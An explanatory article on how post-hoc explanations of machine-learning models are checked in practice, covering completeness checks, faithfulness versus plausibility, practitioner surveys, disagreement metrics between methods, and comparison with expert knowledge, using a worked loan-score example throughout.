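# How explanations of AI models are evaluated in practice: expert comparison, sanity checks and quantitative metrics

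## What an explanation claims and what checking it means

Explainable AI is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain why a model produces its outputs. A model is a function that a computer fits to examples. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes a neural network for critical care that uses facts about a patient, such as age and existing illnesses, to predict whether the patient will die. Each of these inputs is called a feature. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers until its predictions come close to the outcomes in past records.

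Some models are small enough to read directly. The best explanation of such a model is the model itself, as Lundberg and Lee (2017) write in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. Nobody can read a large neural network that way, so people who need to know why it gave a certain answer use a post-hoc explanation, which is an account of the model's behaviour that a separate method produces after training. A radiologist may want one before trusting a cancer prediction, and a developer may want one to find a bug. US law requires lenders who turn an applicant down to state their principal reasons, even when a complex model made the decision.

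In all these cases people act on the explanation, so someone has to judge whether it is correct, but the field has no agreed way to do that. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners in *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, and 44% said that not knowing how to check an explanation's quality was a problem they had encountered.

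Those respondents most often used feature attribution, which gives each feature a number for its contribution to one prediction. For an image, the features are pixels, and software usually draws the numbers as a heat map, also called a saliency map. Contributions have to be measured relative to something, so many methods also need a baseline input, whose values represent the absence of each feature. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, justify this by comparison with how people assign blame, which is by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the suspected cause. For image models, they use an all-black picture as the baseline.

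Three families of attribution method come up constantly:

- LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, switches parts of the input on and off at random, records the model's outputs, and fits a simple weighted sum that imitates the model near the case in question.
- SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee, borrows a rule from game theory: add the features one at a time, in every possible order, and average the change in output that each one brings.
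- Gradient methods measure how steeply the output changes when each input changes slightly. Integrated Gradients, the version that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, adds up those slopes along a straight line from the baseline input to the real one.

### One loan score, two explanations

Suppose a lender scores applicants for risk with this model, where a higher score is worse:

f = 3·postcode + 2·debt + 1·missed payments + 0·income

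One applicant has a value of 1 for all four features, and the baseline input has 0 for all four, so the applicant's score is 6 and the baseline's is 0.

A sum of four terms makes a good test case because people can understand it without a post-hoc method. Setting the postcode to 0 lowers the score by 3. Setting debt to 0 lowers it by 2, setting missed payments to 0 lowers it by 1, and setting income to 0 doesn't change it. Explanation A gives exactly these contributions, (3, 2, 1, 0).

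All three families of method give the same answer for a plain sum. The postcode adds 3 whatever order the features arrive in, so SHAP gives it 3. Lundberg and Lee derive the general formula for linear models with independent features, which is the weight times the difference between the feature's value and its average, with the baseline replacing the average here. Integrated Gradients also gives 3, because the slope with respect to postcode is 3 at every point on the path. LIME fits a weighted sum to a model that is already a weighted sum, so it recovers the model's weights.

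Explanation B comes from a routine that never queries the model. It returns the lender's usual reasons for every applicant, with missed payments at the top: (0, 2, 3, 1).

| Feature | Weight in the model | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Debt | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Income | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | | 6 | 6 |

The bottom row is a check that many attribution methods pass by construction. The literature calls the property completeness (or local accuracy, or efficiency), and it requires that

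sum of the attributions = f(applicant) − f(baseline)

Sundararajan and colleagues call it a sanity check that the accounting is reasonably comprehensive. They think it matters most when people use the score as a quantity, for example when a model estimates insurance premiums from credit features. For the loan, the right-hand side is 6 − 0 = 6, and both explanations pass.

The check is weak because it imposes only one equation on four unknown numbers. Explanation B has the same numbers as explanation A in a different order, and any of the 24 ways to assign 3, 2, 1 and 0 to the four features would pass. Testing a second applicant could expose B, because its fixed numbers would still total 6 even if that applicant's score were 3. But one extra line of code could rescale the numbers to match each score, and B would then pass without being any more accurate.

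A failed completeness check is more informative than a passed one, but it needs careful interpretation. There may be a bug, or the method and the checker may have used different baselines. The method may also simply not guarantee completeness, as with raw gradients. Haufe and colleagues argue that axioms like completeness are meaningful sanity checks but do not define what makes an explanation correct.

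### Faithful, plausible, useful

Explanation B looks fine to a loan officer who expects missed payments to matter most. Whether that makes it a good explanation depends on what "good" means, and people use the word for at least three properties. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines the first two. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a person, which in practice often depends on how well it matches what that person already believes. The third property, usefulness, is whether people do a stated task better with the explanation than without it. An explanation can have any one of these properties and lack another.

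An explanation can be plausible without being faithful to the model's computation. Some systems add a text generator to a model and train the generator on explanations that people wrote. This training rewards text that resembles a human's reasons, whether or not it reflects what the model computed. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. A convincing but false explanation may be the worst possible case there, since the judge has no reason to doubt it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) makes the same point about language models, whose explanations can be fluent and persuasive but miss the computations that influenced the output.

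An explanation can also look wrong but accurately reflect what the model does. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of held-out posts correctly. LIME's explanation of one prediction highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which are words from message headers. These are absurd reasons for classifying a text about religion, but the classifier had picked up on them. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. On religious and atheist web pages from outside the newsgroups, the classifier's accuracy was only 57.3%. Anyone who rejected the explanation because it looked wrong would have missed evidence that the model was bad.

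That explanation was also useful, and a second experiment by the same team measured usefulness. They deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. Of 27 graduate students who saw ten of its predictions, 10 trusted it and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After they saw explanations that highlighted the snow, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The same students answered both times, so a second look at the pictures may explain some of the shift, but probably not most of it.

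An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users find the punctuation unconvincing, distrust those outputs, and make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. More generally, users will perform better whenever explanations tend to look more convincing for right answers than for wrong ones.

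A faithful explanation can be useless. A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the input that would flip the decision. Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that even when the explanation describes the model's decision boundary perfectly, the change may be one an applicant can't make, such as a different age or race.

So the property to check depends on what the explanation is for. Moshkovitz and colleagues allow that faithfulness may not be needed when a user only wants to know whether to rely on a particular output. By contrast, *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) analyses the official interpretation of the American rules on loan refusals, which requires that the stated reasons "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". One purpose of the law is to discourage discrimination,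 and a lender would defeat that purpose by giving innocuous reasons in place of the real ones, as Explanation B does by leaving out the postcode.

Faithfulness also comes in degrees. An explanation shorter than the model leaves something out, and Ribeiro and colleagues concede that a completely faithful one would often have to describe the model in full. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that looking for single counterexamples is unproductive, because every method will have some. They prefer to ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given task and type of input.

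### Why there is usually no answer key

The obvious way to check an explanation is to compare it with the correct one, called the ground truth. This takes a minute for the loan score, but for a real model we usually don't have the correct explanation, for several reasons.

People confuse two kinds of ground truth. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes the features that are responsible for the outcome in the world from the features that influence the model's prediction. Faithfulness concerns only the model. Haufe and colleagues show how far the two can differ even when the model is excellent. Suppose a disease depends on blood pressure and not on age, but normal blood pressure varies with age. A good model will use age to correct the blood-pressure reading, so age gets a weight although it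 carries no information about the disease by itself. A doctor who marks "age" as an error is right that the disease does not depend on age, but the explanation is still faithful because the model uses it.

Human-written explanations can't serve as the standard for correctness either. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that people who understood the model well enough to write them would not need the model explained. A researcher also can't outline the bird in a photograph and treat the outline as the correct saliency map, because the model may also be using the background, as *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) notes.

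The remaining option is to experiment on the model by removing a feature and seeing how the output changes. In the loan formula, setting an input to 0 is harmless. In a photograph, the removed part has to be replaced with something, and the resulting image may be unlike anything in the training data. The score can then fall because the image is strange, whether or not the removed part mattered. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that every empirical test they could think of failed to separate the effects of altering the data from faults in the model and faults in the attribution method.

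Even complete knowledge of the model may not determine a single correct explanation, because features interact. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, use the model f = x₁·x₂ with both inputs at 1. Against a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients splits the credit evenly, (½, ½). Against a baseline of (1, 0) it gives (0, 1), since only the second input has changed. Both answers are valid because each explains the change from a different baseline. Methods can also disagree when the baseline is fixed. Sundararajan and colleagues take the smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂), with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zeros. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, which sets the minimum, while the averaging rule behind SHAP gives each input a half. Both splits pass the adding-up check, and Sundararajan and colleagues, who invented Integrated Gradients, call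 it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one.

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that, for reasonably rich classes of model, any complete and linear attribution method can fail to do better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves. A method is linear if its attributions for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of their attributions. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear. SHAP can still work on particular models, and it is exactly right on the loan formula. The researchers recommend defining the task concretely first. Running the model many times on relevant inputs can then beat more complex attribution methods.

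### Stating the claim first

Checking an explanation's accuracy requires knowing what it claims, and a list of numbers alone does not specify that. Shanklin and colleagues distinguish several readings of an attribution. Under these readings, explanation A, (3, 2, 1, 0), could be a forecast that resetting the postcode lowers the score by 3, a ranking of postcode above debt, or a selection of the top two features as the reasons to print in a letter.

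All of these claims are true together for a plain sum, but when features interact, some can be true while others are false, as in an example from the same paper. A short credit history and heavy use of available credit raise an applicant's risk by 4, but only in combination. Late payments add 3 on their own and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A SHAP-style method divides the 4 equally, giving 2 each to credit history and credit use, so a letter with room for two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting the credit-use figure alone would cut the risk by 4, more than fixing either of the listed factors. If that figure was a clerical error, the letter gives the applicant no reason to look at it. The attribution is defensible as a division of responsibility but fails as advice on what to check.

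Papers that introduce explanation methods seldom spell this out. Haufe and colleagues complain that they rarely state which conclusions a user may draw and under what assumptions, and that the algorithm often ends up as its own definition of importance. The person doing the checking then has to supply the claim. Four questions do most of the work, answered here for the loan:

1. What does the explanation cover? One applicant's score of 6, compared with a score of 0 for an input of all zeros. It does not cover the lender's policy in general, or whether this applicant would really default. The comparison is itself a choice. Shanklin and colleagues argue that a refusal letter should compare the applicant with somebody near the approval line, because that is the standard the applicant missed.
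2. Who is it for? The applicant, a loan officer and an auditor can all read the same four numbers and take different things from them.
3. What will that person decide with it? An applicant is looking for an error to dispute or a debt to pay down. An auditor may be deciding whether the postcode belongs in the model at all, and needs to see it whether or not the applicant can do anything about it.
4. What result would show that the explanation is wrong? A check that cannot refute an explanation cannot fail, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) puts it, so the checker should write this down before running anything. If explanation A is a forecast, then setting the postcode to 0 and running the model again should give a score of 3. Any other score refutes it.

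## How people check explanations in real projects

Most of the evidence on how people check explanations comes from surveys and interviews, so it is evidence of what people say they do. For the most direct count, Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed people with first-hand experience of explanation methods, asking them to describe a recent project and how they had evaluated the correctness of its explanations. Forty-three people answered. The researchers left nine of them out of the main results because they had used only models simple enough to read directly, and so had no separate explanation to check. The percentages in the paper refer to the other 34, who had all used at least one post-hoc method.

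### What 34 users of post-hoc explanations did

| How they evaluated correctness | People | Share of 34 | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compared the explanations with expert knowledge | 15 | 44.1% | 29–61% |
| Ran sanity checks relevant to the problem domain | 13 | 38.2% | 24–55% |
| Used a clear quantitative metric | 12 | 35.3% | 21–52% |
| Did not evaluate, but expected the explanations to be correct because they matched expectations | 5 | 14.7% | 6–30% |
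| Ran a user study | 4 | 11.8% | 5–27% |
| Did not evaluate, and were not sure | 3 | 8.8% | 3–23% |

The last column, which is not in the paper, gives a rough range for each share in a larger population, assuming the 34 people were a random sample of it.

The choice of check matters for the loan score, because different checks would give different verdicts. Comparison with the loan officer's expectations would favour Explanation B, even though Explanation A is correct. A developer who knows that the model ignores income could use that fact as a domain sanity check, and B would fail because it gives income a contribution of 1. With metrics, the result would depend on which one was used, since both explanations pass the completeness check but only A correctly predicts the effect of resetting the postcode.

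Respondents could tick several answers, and they made 52 selections in all. Eight people said they had not evaluated correctness. If those eight ticked nothing else, the other 26 made 44 selections, an average of about 1.7 kinds of check each.

The distinction between checking and not checking is less clear than it looks in the table. Five people had done no evaluation but expected the explanations to be right because they matched expectations. A doctor who builds a model and finds that its explanations fit medical knowledge could truthfully choose either that answer or the one about expert knowledge.

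Few of the 34 reported a user study, although 20 wanted their explanations to increase trust and ten were explaining a model to non-experts. Of the 20 who wanted to increase trust, at least 16 did not report one. Some may have run a user study for another purpose and left it out, since the question was only about correctness.

The respondents' methods varied even more than their checks. They named 40 distinct methods in total, and the 24 users of feature attribution alone named 16. When asked why they had picked a particular method, 18 people (52.9%) said it was easy to implement or well documented, 16 (47.1%) said it was popular, and 10 (29.4%) said rigorous research and testing backed it. Choosing a popular method can be sensible if its other users have tested it, but the survey gives little reason to assume they have.

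Fifteen people said that they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. At most eight of them had skipped evaluation, so at least seven ran some kind of check without being confident that they knew how. Fifteen people said that explanations had helped significantly with their goals, 11 said moderately, five said slightly, and one said not at all. Two said that the question did not apply.

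The two groups of 15 could be entirely different people. But 26 of the 34 respondents reported significant or moderate help, so at least seven of those 26 did not know how to check quality. Both answers can be true, because an explanation can be useful without being faithful. Some people could also have felt helped by explanations that were wrong. Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that people who liked explanations may have been more willing to answer the survey, and that earlier researchers found enthusiasm among data scientists who misunderstood their tools.

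### How much the survey can establish

The data do not establish the order of the three most common checks. Only three more people consulted expert knowledge than used metrics. The overlapping ranges in the table don't quite prove that the order is uncertain, because the same people answered about both checks and the published totals don't show who ticked which combination. The pattern that would most favour a real difference is that all 12 metric users also consulted expert knowledge, and three other people consulted expert knowledge without using a metric. Even then, if people had no preference between the two checks, those three would all fall on the same side a quarter of the time.

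The sample is also unusual in that 24 of the 34 respondents (about 71%) were academics. Six (about 18%) worked in industry, two came from research institutes, one came from a standards organization, and one gave no affiliation. Only three respondents named regulatory compliance as a goal. The respondents were not a random sample of all users of explanations, and the ranges in the table account only for chance. They would not reflect any bias that arose if, for example, academics used metrics more than bank employees do.

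None of the nine users of readable models used a quantitative metric, so leaving them out raises the share of people who used one from 27.9% of all 43 to 35.3% of the remaining 34. The exclusion is reasonable, because an explanation that is the model itself cannot misdescribe it. But Moshkovitz and colleagues note that some of the nine seem to have understood "correctness" as usefulness to domain experts. Some of the 34 may have read the question the same way, and their answers would then be partly about usefulness rather than faithfulness.

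The researchers also write that practitioners ignore objective metrics because nobody has shown that the metrics are relevant to real work. The answers cannot support this, because the published results include no question about why people did not use a metric. Cost or unfamiliarity could explain it as well. It is also odd to single out metrics as the thing people ignore, since only three fewer people chose them than chose the most common answer.

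No single check was close to universal among these people, and a noticeable minority did no checking. Eight in 34 is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 12% to 40%.

### What interviewers had already found

Earlier interviews give more detail about practice inside companies, where the survey is weakest. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about fifty people from about thirty organizations. Around twenty were data scientists whose teams did not yet use explanation tools, and the other thirty or so described how organizations had deployed them.

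The researchers list eight deployed uses and the criterion each organization used to compare explanations. Three used completeness: a loan-repayment model explained to loan officers, an insurance model explained to risk analysts, and a malicious-review detector explained to content moderators. A smile-detection project used a faithfulness measure. A cash-distribution project used sensitivity, which is roughly how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. The other three used norms, which measure the size of a set of numbers, such as the distance between an input and its counterfactual.

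These organizations did have numerical criteria, but a precise criterion can still be too weak. Completeness is the adding-up check that Explanation B passes. In all three of the listed uses that relied on completeness, the person reading the explanation was not a machine-learning engineer. A loan officer has fewer ways than an engineer to notice that the numbers add up correctly but misdescribe the model.

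Most organizations in the study gave explanations to their own engineers, who used them as sanity checks on the model. This doesn't test whether the explanations are accurate. An engineer who sees a strange feature at the top of a list and starts repairing the model is assuming that the list is correct. If it isn't, the engineer may be trying to fix a problem the model doesn't have. Bhatt and colleagues also found that organizations generally treated the judgement of domain experts as "the implicit ground truth for explanations", and that some had experts review an explanation before users saw it.

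Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed 22 practitioners from 20 companies, in fields such as banking, healthcare and transportation, for *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*. Many used test cases, which are inputs on which the model should behave in a known way. Developers often wrote these with business or medical experts. Practitioners also ranked features by importance and checked whether the top ones were plausible. One consultant said that the top features were usually banal, and that anything new tended to appear around fifth or sixth place. This suggests that checking only the top features is a weak test, because almost any method might find the obvious ones.

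Some interviewees had rerun the same method. A data scientist at a bank described LIME as "highly volatile, depending on the seed" (the seed is the number that fixes the method's random choices). If the explanation changes substantially between runs while the model and the applicant stay the same, at least some of the explanations must be inaccurate. SHAP gave this person consistent results, though they added, "I'm not saying that's good enough." They were right to be cautious, because consistent results don't show that an explanation is accurate. Explanation B returns the same numbers every time because it never uses the model.

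The same interviews show how expectations can shape the explanation itself. A data scientist in healthcare said that doctors had named five things they always look at, and that the model's output had to include them. This may make the display more useful, but if a team chooses what to show based on what doctors expect, the doctors' approval is weak evidence that the explanation is accurate. Another interviewee used the word "superstition" for clients' beliefs that turn out to be "folk wisdom that isn't factual". When a model contradicts a client's belief, the client may be the one who is wrong. Hong and colleagues found that developers often had to use their own judgement to settle such conflicts.

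Interviews rely on people's accounts of their own work, and people may remember themselves as more careful than they were. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues instead watched data scientists at work. Eleven people at a large technology company each received a data set drawn from the 1994 US census, a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, and one of two tools. Five used SHAP, and six used a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature and so can be read directly.

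The researchers had built six common problems into the task. For example, they replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age in the data, which made the predicted income jump at 38. Four of the 11 participants noticed this. Only one noticed that the same type of government job appeared under three names. On average, people caught about 2.5 of the six problems, even though any sign of confusion or suspicion counted as a catch. Still, they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7, and their confidence that the explanations were reasonable at 5.0. One participant looked at the jump, said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it", and concluded that it made sense.

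That experiment tested whether people could use an explanation to find faults in data and models. A follow-up survey of 197 data scientists came closer to testing whether they could spot a bad explanation. About half saw the real charts, and the others saw charts in which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important. The two groups did not differ detectably in how reasonable they found the explanations, but people who saw the rearranged charts were less confident that the model was reasonable.

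The participants seem to have noticed that something was wrong and blamed the model, when the fault was in the chart. The engineers' sanity checks that Bhatt and colleagues described carry the same risk. The study had only about fifty people for each combination of tool and chart, so it could have missed a small difference. Participants also had to answer from prepared output and could not explore the model themselves. More experienced data scientists were less inclined to favour deployment based on nonsensical charts, but about two thirds of all participants still rated the model favourably for deployment.

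Some of the 11 observed participants trusted the tools partly because of their reputation. One reasoned that SHAP was publicly available and "must be doing something right". Another admitted not fully understanding SHAP values but carried on because the tool was popular. These remarks suggest that the 16 survey respondents who chose a method for its popularity may also have relied on it without fully understanding it. Kaur and colleagues had given every participant a tutorial on the tool, so a lack of documentation was not the whole problem.

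Later interviews found no sign that industry had settled on a procedure. Habiba, Habib and colleagues (2024), in *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?*, interviewed 14 practitioners from 11 companies, nine of them German. Ten of the 14 described trouble communicating with non-technical people, and seven named the lack of standardized approaches as a challenge. One data scientist said people had to choose an approach case by case, depending on the project and the type of data. Another said ready-made solutions were missing and the work often required custom implementations. The researchers' summary of practices lists "no standard practices" for eight of the 14 people.

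Habiba and colleagues asked about explainability in general, including how to produce an explanation and present it to a customer, so their results provide little evidence of how often anyone tests an explanation for correctness. The results do suggest one reason why comparing across projects is hard. If each team builds its own explanation for its own audience, one team's test may not fit another team's product.

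### Explanations written by language models

Most of these studies are about scores and charts, but language models can also explain an answer in ordinary sentences. Eight of the 34 survey respondents had used explanations based on language models. Checking thousands of paragraphs requires a different approach from reviewing a ranked list of features.

For *ExCritique*, Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque (2026) interviewed five research scientists at large technology companies, two professors and two PhD students about how explanations are evaluated. Three of the nine had not evaluated explanations directly and spoke from related work, such as judging translations or summaries. All nine said that automated metrics and automated judges, which are AI models that grade another model's text, were becoming popular. The five people in industry said that such judges were almost always their default for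 open-ended text, because human ratings usually took too long. The academics were more willing to collect human ratings. One professor typically had people rate a small part of the data and compared their ratings with the automated scores.

Comparing a judge with people on a sample tests the judge, at least for qualities that people can see in the text. Not everyone was this systematic. One participant said that teams usually sampled examples instead of inspecting them all, and called this "not very satisfactory". Another explained, "if the score is aligned with my judgment, then I trust it." That resembles the survey answer about explanations that matched expectations. A person who accepts a score because it agrees with their own view still relies mainly on that view, even though they have added a step to the evaluation.

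The interviewees also mostly wanted to measure something other than faithfulness. Five named factualness as a useful metric, and others mentioned relevance, clarity and logical consistency. An explanation can score high on all of these even if it has nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. For example, a language model could guess "rain" from the caption of a photograph of a wet street, then write a true and well-organized paragraph about the puddles. Hossain and colleagues also distinguish between an explanation that fits the model's answer and one that shows how the model arrived at it.

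They then built an interface for inspecting explanations alongside their scores and tested it with 16 people. Each person spent ten minutes with it and ten minutes with a spreadsheet-like alternative. With the new interface, people examined about six explanations and flagged 2.4 possible problems on average, compared with 1.7 using the alternative. Nobody independently verified that the flagged problems were real. At six explanations every ten minutes, reviewing a thousand would take about 28 hours, which helps explain why teams sample or automate.

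An example from the same study shows how a single score can hide an error. A model given a picture of a cow and a sheep described their relationship as symbiotic, when the correct answer was competitive. One score measured how many of the relevant things in the picture the explanation mentioned. The explanation mentioned both animals, so it received a perfect 1.0. Two other scores were lower, at 0.33 and 0.48, so someone who looked at all three would at least have had a reason to read the explanation.

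### When two explanations disagree

One informal way to check an explanation, without an expert or a metric, is to run a second method and see whether it gives the same answer. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. All of them used methods such as LIME and SHAP in their daily work, and 22 said they almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction. Twenty-one had often found some disagreement between the results.

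Twenty-one of the 25 interviewees said that two explanations disagree when their top features differ, and they usually looked at the top five to ten. Nineteen counted opposite signs as disagreement, for example when a bankruptcy raises the chance of a loan refusal in one explanation and lowers it in another. Eighteen counted differences in the order of the top features. Almost nobody compared the numbers themselves, and 24 said that values from different methods were not directly comparable, because LIME reports the weights of a fitted linear model while SHAP divides the model's output among the features.

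Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Three of them are enough to show the idea, with features ranked by the size of their attributions, ignoring the sign, and *k* standing for the length of the top list:

- Feature agreement is the number of features that appear in both top-*k* lists, divided by *k*.
- Rank agreement is the number of features that appear in both top-*k* lists at the same position, divided by *k*.
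- Rank correlation compares two complete rankings on a scale from 1 (the same order) to −1 (the reverse order). Without ties, it equals 1 − 6·Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of features and d is the difference between a feature's two ranks.

For the loan, Explanation A is (3, 2, 1, 0) and Explanation B is (0, 2, 3, 1), which gives these ranks:

| Feature | Rank in A | Rank in B | d | d² |
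|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode | 1 | 4 | −3 | 9 |
| Debt | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Missed payments | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Income | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The top two features are postcode and debt in A, and missed payments and debt in B. They share only debt, so feature agreement is 1/2. Debt ranks second in both lists, so rank agreement is also 1/2. The squared rank differences add up to 14, so rank correlation is 1 − (6 × 14)/(4 × 15) = 1 − 84/60 = −0.4, which means the two explanations order the features in somewhat opposite ways.

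A feature agreement of 1/2 is what chance would give here. If the four features were ranked at random, the top two would share one feature with A's top two on average. Feature agreement also depends on the length of the list, because it is always 1 when the list includes all four features, however badly the explanations conflict.

This affects how to read some published results. Krishna and colleagues measured agreement between the top five features in explanations on COMPAS, a seven-feature data set about criminal defendants. Two lists of five features drawn from the same seven must share at least three, so feature agreement cannot fall below 0.6, and random lists would average about 0.71. The researchers found that explanations tended to score somewhat higher on feature agreement than on most of their other measures. This unavoidable overlap accounts for part of the difference. Feature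 agreement scores should be reported with the chance level.

The full experiment compared six methods on data about defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs. The methods disagreed severely on news text, where each word is a feature. Rank agreement over the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. For photographs, it made a large difference whether the methods scored regions or pixels. LIME and a version of SHAP had a rank correlation of about 0.90 when they scored whole regions of an image. The correlation was only 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages slopes around the input, when they scored individual pixels.

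Some of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things, not because one of them is wrong. For example, a different loan applicant might have a postcode value of 1 and a debt value of 4. A plain gradient gives the slopes, 3 for postcode and 2 for debt, so it ranks postcode first. Gradient-times-input multiplies each slope by the feature's value, giving 3 for postcode and 8 for debt, so it ranks debt first. Both rankings are correct, because one more unit of postcode would change the score more than one more unit of debt, but the applicant's existing debt contributes more to the score than their postcode does.

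The methods in the experiment divided along these lines. On the defendant data, plain gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient-times-input with Integrated Gradients, while pairs from different groups consistently disagreed. For a weighted sum with a baseline of zeros, Integrated Gradients and gradient-times-input are the same calculation. A good deal of the conflict between gradient methods may therefore come from comparing methods that measure different things.

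Agreement between methods does not prove correctness either. The measures are symmetrical, so a rank correlation of −0.4 between A and B doesn't show that A is the correct one. If the lender had a second routine that also returned the usual reasons, it would agree perfectly with B. A second method is most informative when it makes the same kind of claim as the first but reaches it in a different way. A disagreement is then a good reason to test the model directly.

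To see how people choose between conflicting explanations, Krishna and colleagues ran an online study with another 25 participants, 13 from academia and 12 from industry. Each participant saw five pairs of charts, and the two charts in each pair used different methods to explain the same prediction about a defendant. According to the paper's appendix, the researchers picked the case where each pair of methods ranked the features most similarly. Even so, in 68% of responses, participants said the explanations mostly or completely disagreed.

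When participants saw a disagreement, they could pick one of the explanations or answer "it depends", and they chose "it depends" in 38% of cases. They picked SHAP most often, in about two thirds of the disagreements that involved it, and gradient-times-input least often, in 7%. They gave three main reasons for their choices. In 33% of cases, they thought one method was inherently better because of its theory, its stability or its more recent publication. In 32%, one explanation matched their intuition better. In 23%, they said LIME and SHAP were the right tools for data in tables.

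Two of those three reasons concern the method's reputation or general suitability, so they would be the same whatever the chart showed. The third, intuition, does depend on the chart, but it favors plausible explanations, such as Explanation B. The participants were working only from charts, so the study does not show what they would have done with access to the model and time to change an input.

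The study's headline figure is that 86% of responses described either an arbitrary rule or no way at all of resolving disagreements. This figure is based on only 14 of the 25 participants, so it does not describe the whole group or data scientists in general. Five of the 25 had never used explanation methods at work, and one more declined to answer. Of the remaining 19, five said they did not observe disagreements, and three of those five had not really paid attention to the issue. Of the other 14, seven had personal rules of thumb, five had no clear way to decide, and two said they would use a metric, such as one for faithfulness.

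Twelve of 14 is 86%, but with a sample that small, the true share could be anywhere from about 60% to 96%, even if the sample were random. "Arbitrary" is also the researchers' own label. Some of the rules of thumb, such as picking a method because it was easy to use or recently published, have little to do with accuracy. But another was to pick a method for its theoretical grounding, which can be a good reason if the theory fits the question.

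The results from Krishna and colleagues and from the 2026 survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues don't show that practice has improved, because the two studies asked different questions. Krishna and colleagues asked how people resolve a conflict between explanations, and two in 14 would use a metric. Moshkovitz and colleagues asked how people evaluate correctness in the first place, and 12 in 34 used one.

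## Comparing explanations with expert knowledge

Comparison with expert knowledge was the check that people named most often in the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, and it is also the most convenient. A hospital that builds a diagnostic model already employs doctors, and a bank already employs loan officers. These experts can judge an explanation without access to the model's internals, which helps when the supplier keeps those secret. The result is also easy to report, since everyone understands a sentence like "the radiologists agreed with the heat maps".

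Bhatt and colleagues found that companies implicitly treat expert judgement as the ground truth, and that many see a small gap between explanations and expert intuition as the key to success. A team that aims to minimize this gap will tend to drop any method that surprises the experts, even if the surprise comes from something strange in the model.

Formal expert evaluation is rarer than the survey might suggest. *Clinicians' Voice* (Röber, Goedhart and Birbil, 2024) cites a review of 512 articles on explainable AI, of which almost 60% contained no evaluation and only 8% had domain experts assess the explanations qualitatively. The survey asked people about their own projects, and they could have counted a quick look by a colleague as expert comparison.

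### Four ways to compare

The loosest form is an informal review, in which an expert looks at finished explanations and decides whether they make sense. *LungCraft*, which describes a lung-cancer diagnosis system, gives an unusually frank account of one. Two reviewers from the researchers' own institution looked at heat maps for six cases, without a standard blinding protocol. Both rated five of the maps clinically relevant, and they disagreed about the sixth. The paper reports this as a Cohen's kappa of 0.45. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance:

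κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The formula gives 0.45 if the reviewers put the sixth case into two different lower categories. Observed agreement is then 5/6, chance agreement is 25/36, and κ is 5/11. If one reviewer had called the sixth map relevant, κ would have been 0 (chance-level agreement), and if that reviewer had chosen the same lower category as the other, it would have been 1 (perfect agreement). With six cases, a single rating can therefore change κ from 0 to 1. The researchers call the review exploratory and do not claim that it establishes clinical validity.

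In a stricter form of this comparison, the expert ranks the features before seeing the explanation, and evaluators then compare the two rankings. This suits tabular data. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), which proposes a way to assess and report explanations, gives the example of a heart-disease model, where a doctor would expect high blood pressure and cholesterol to rank near the top.

For images, experts can outline the region that matters, and software then measures how much of the heat map falls inside the outline. *Evaluating Explainability* suggests marking the surroundings of a lesion as well as the lesion, because radiologists often use both.

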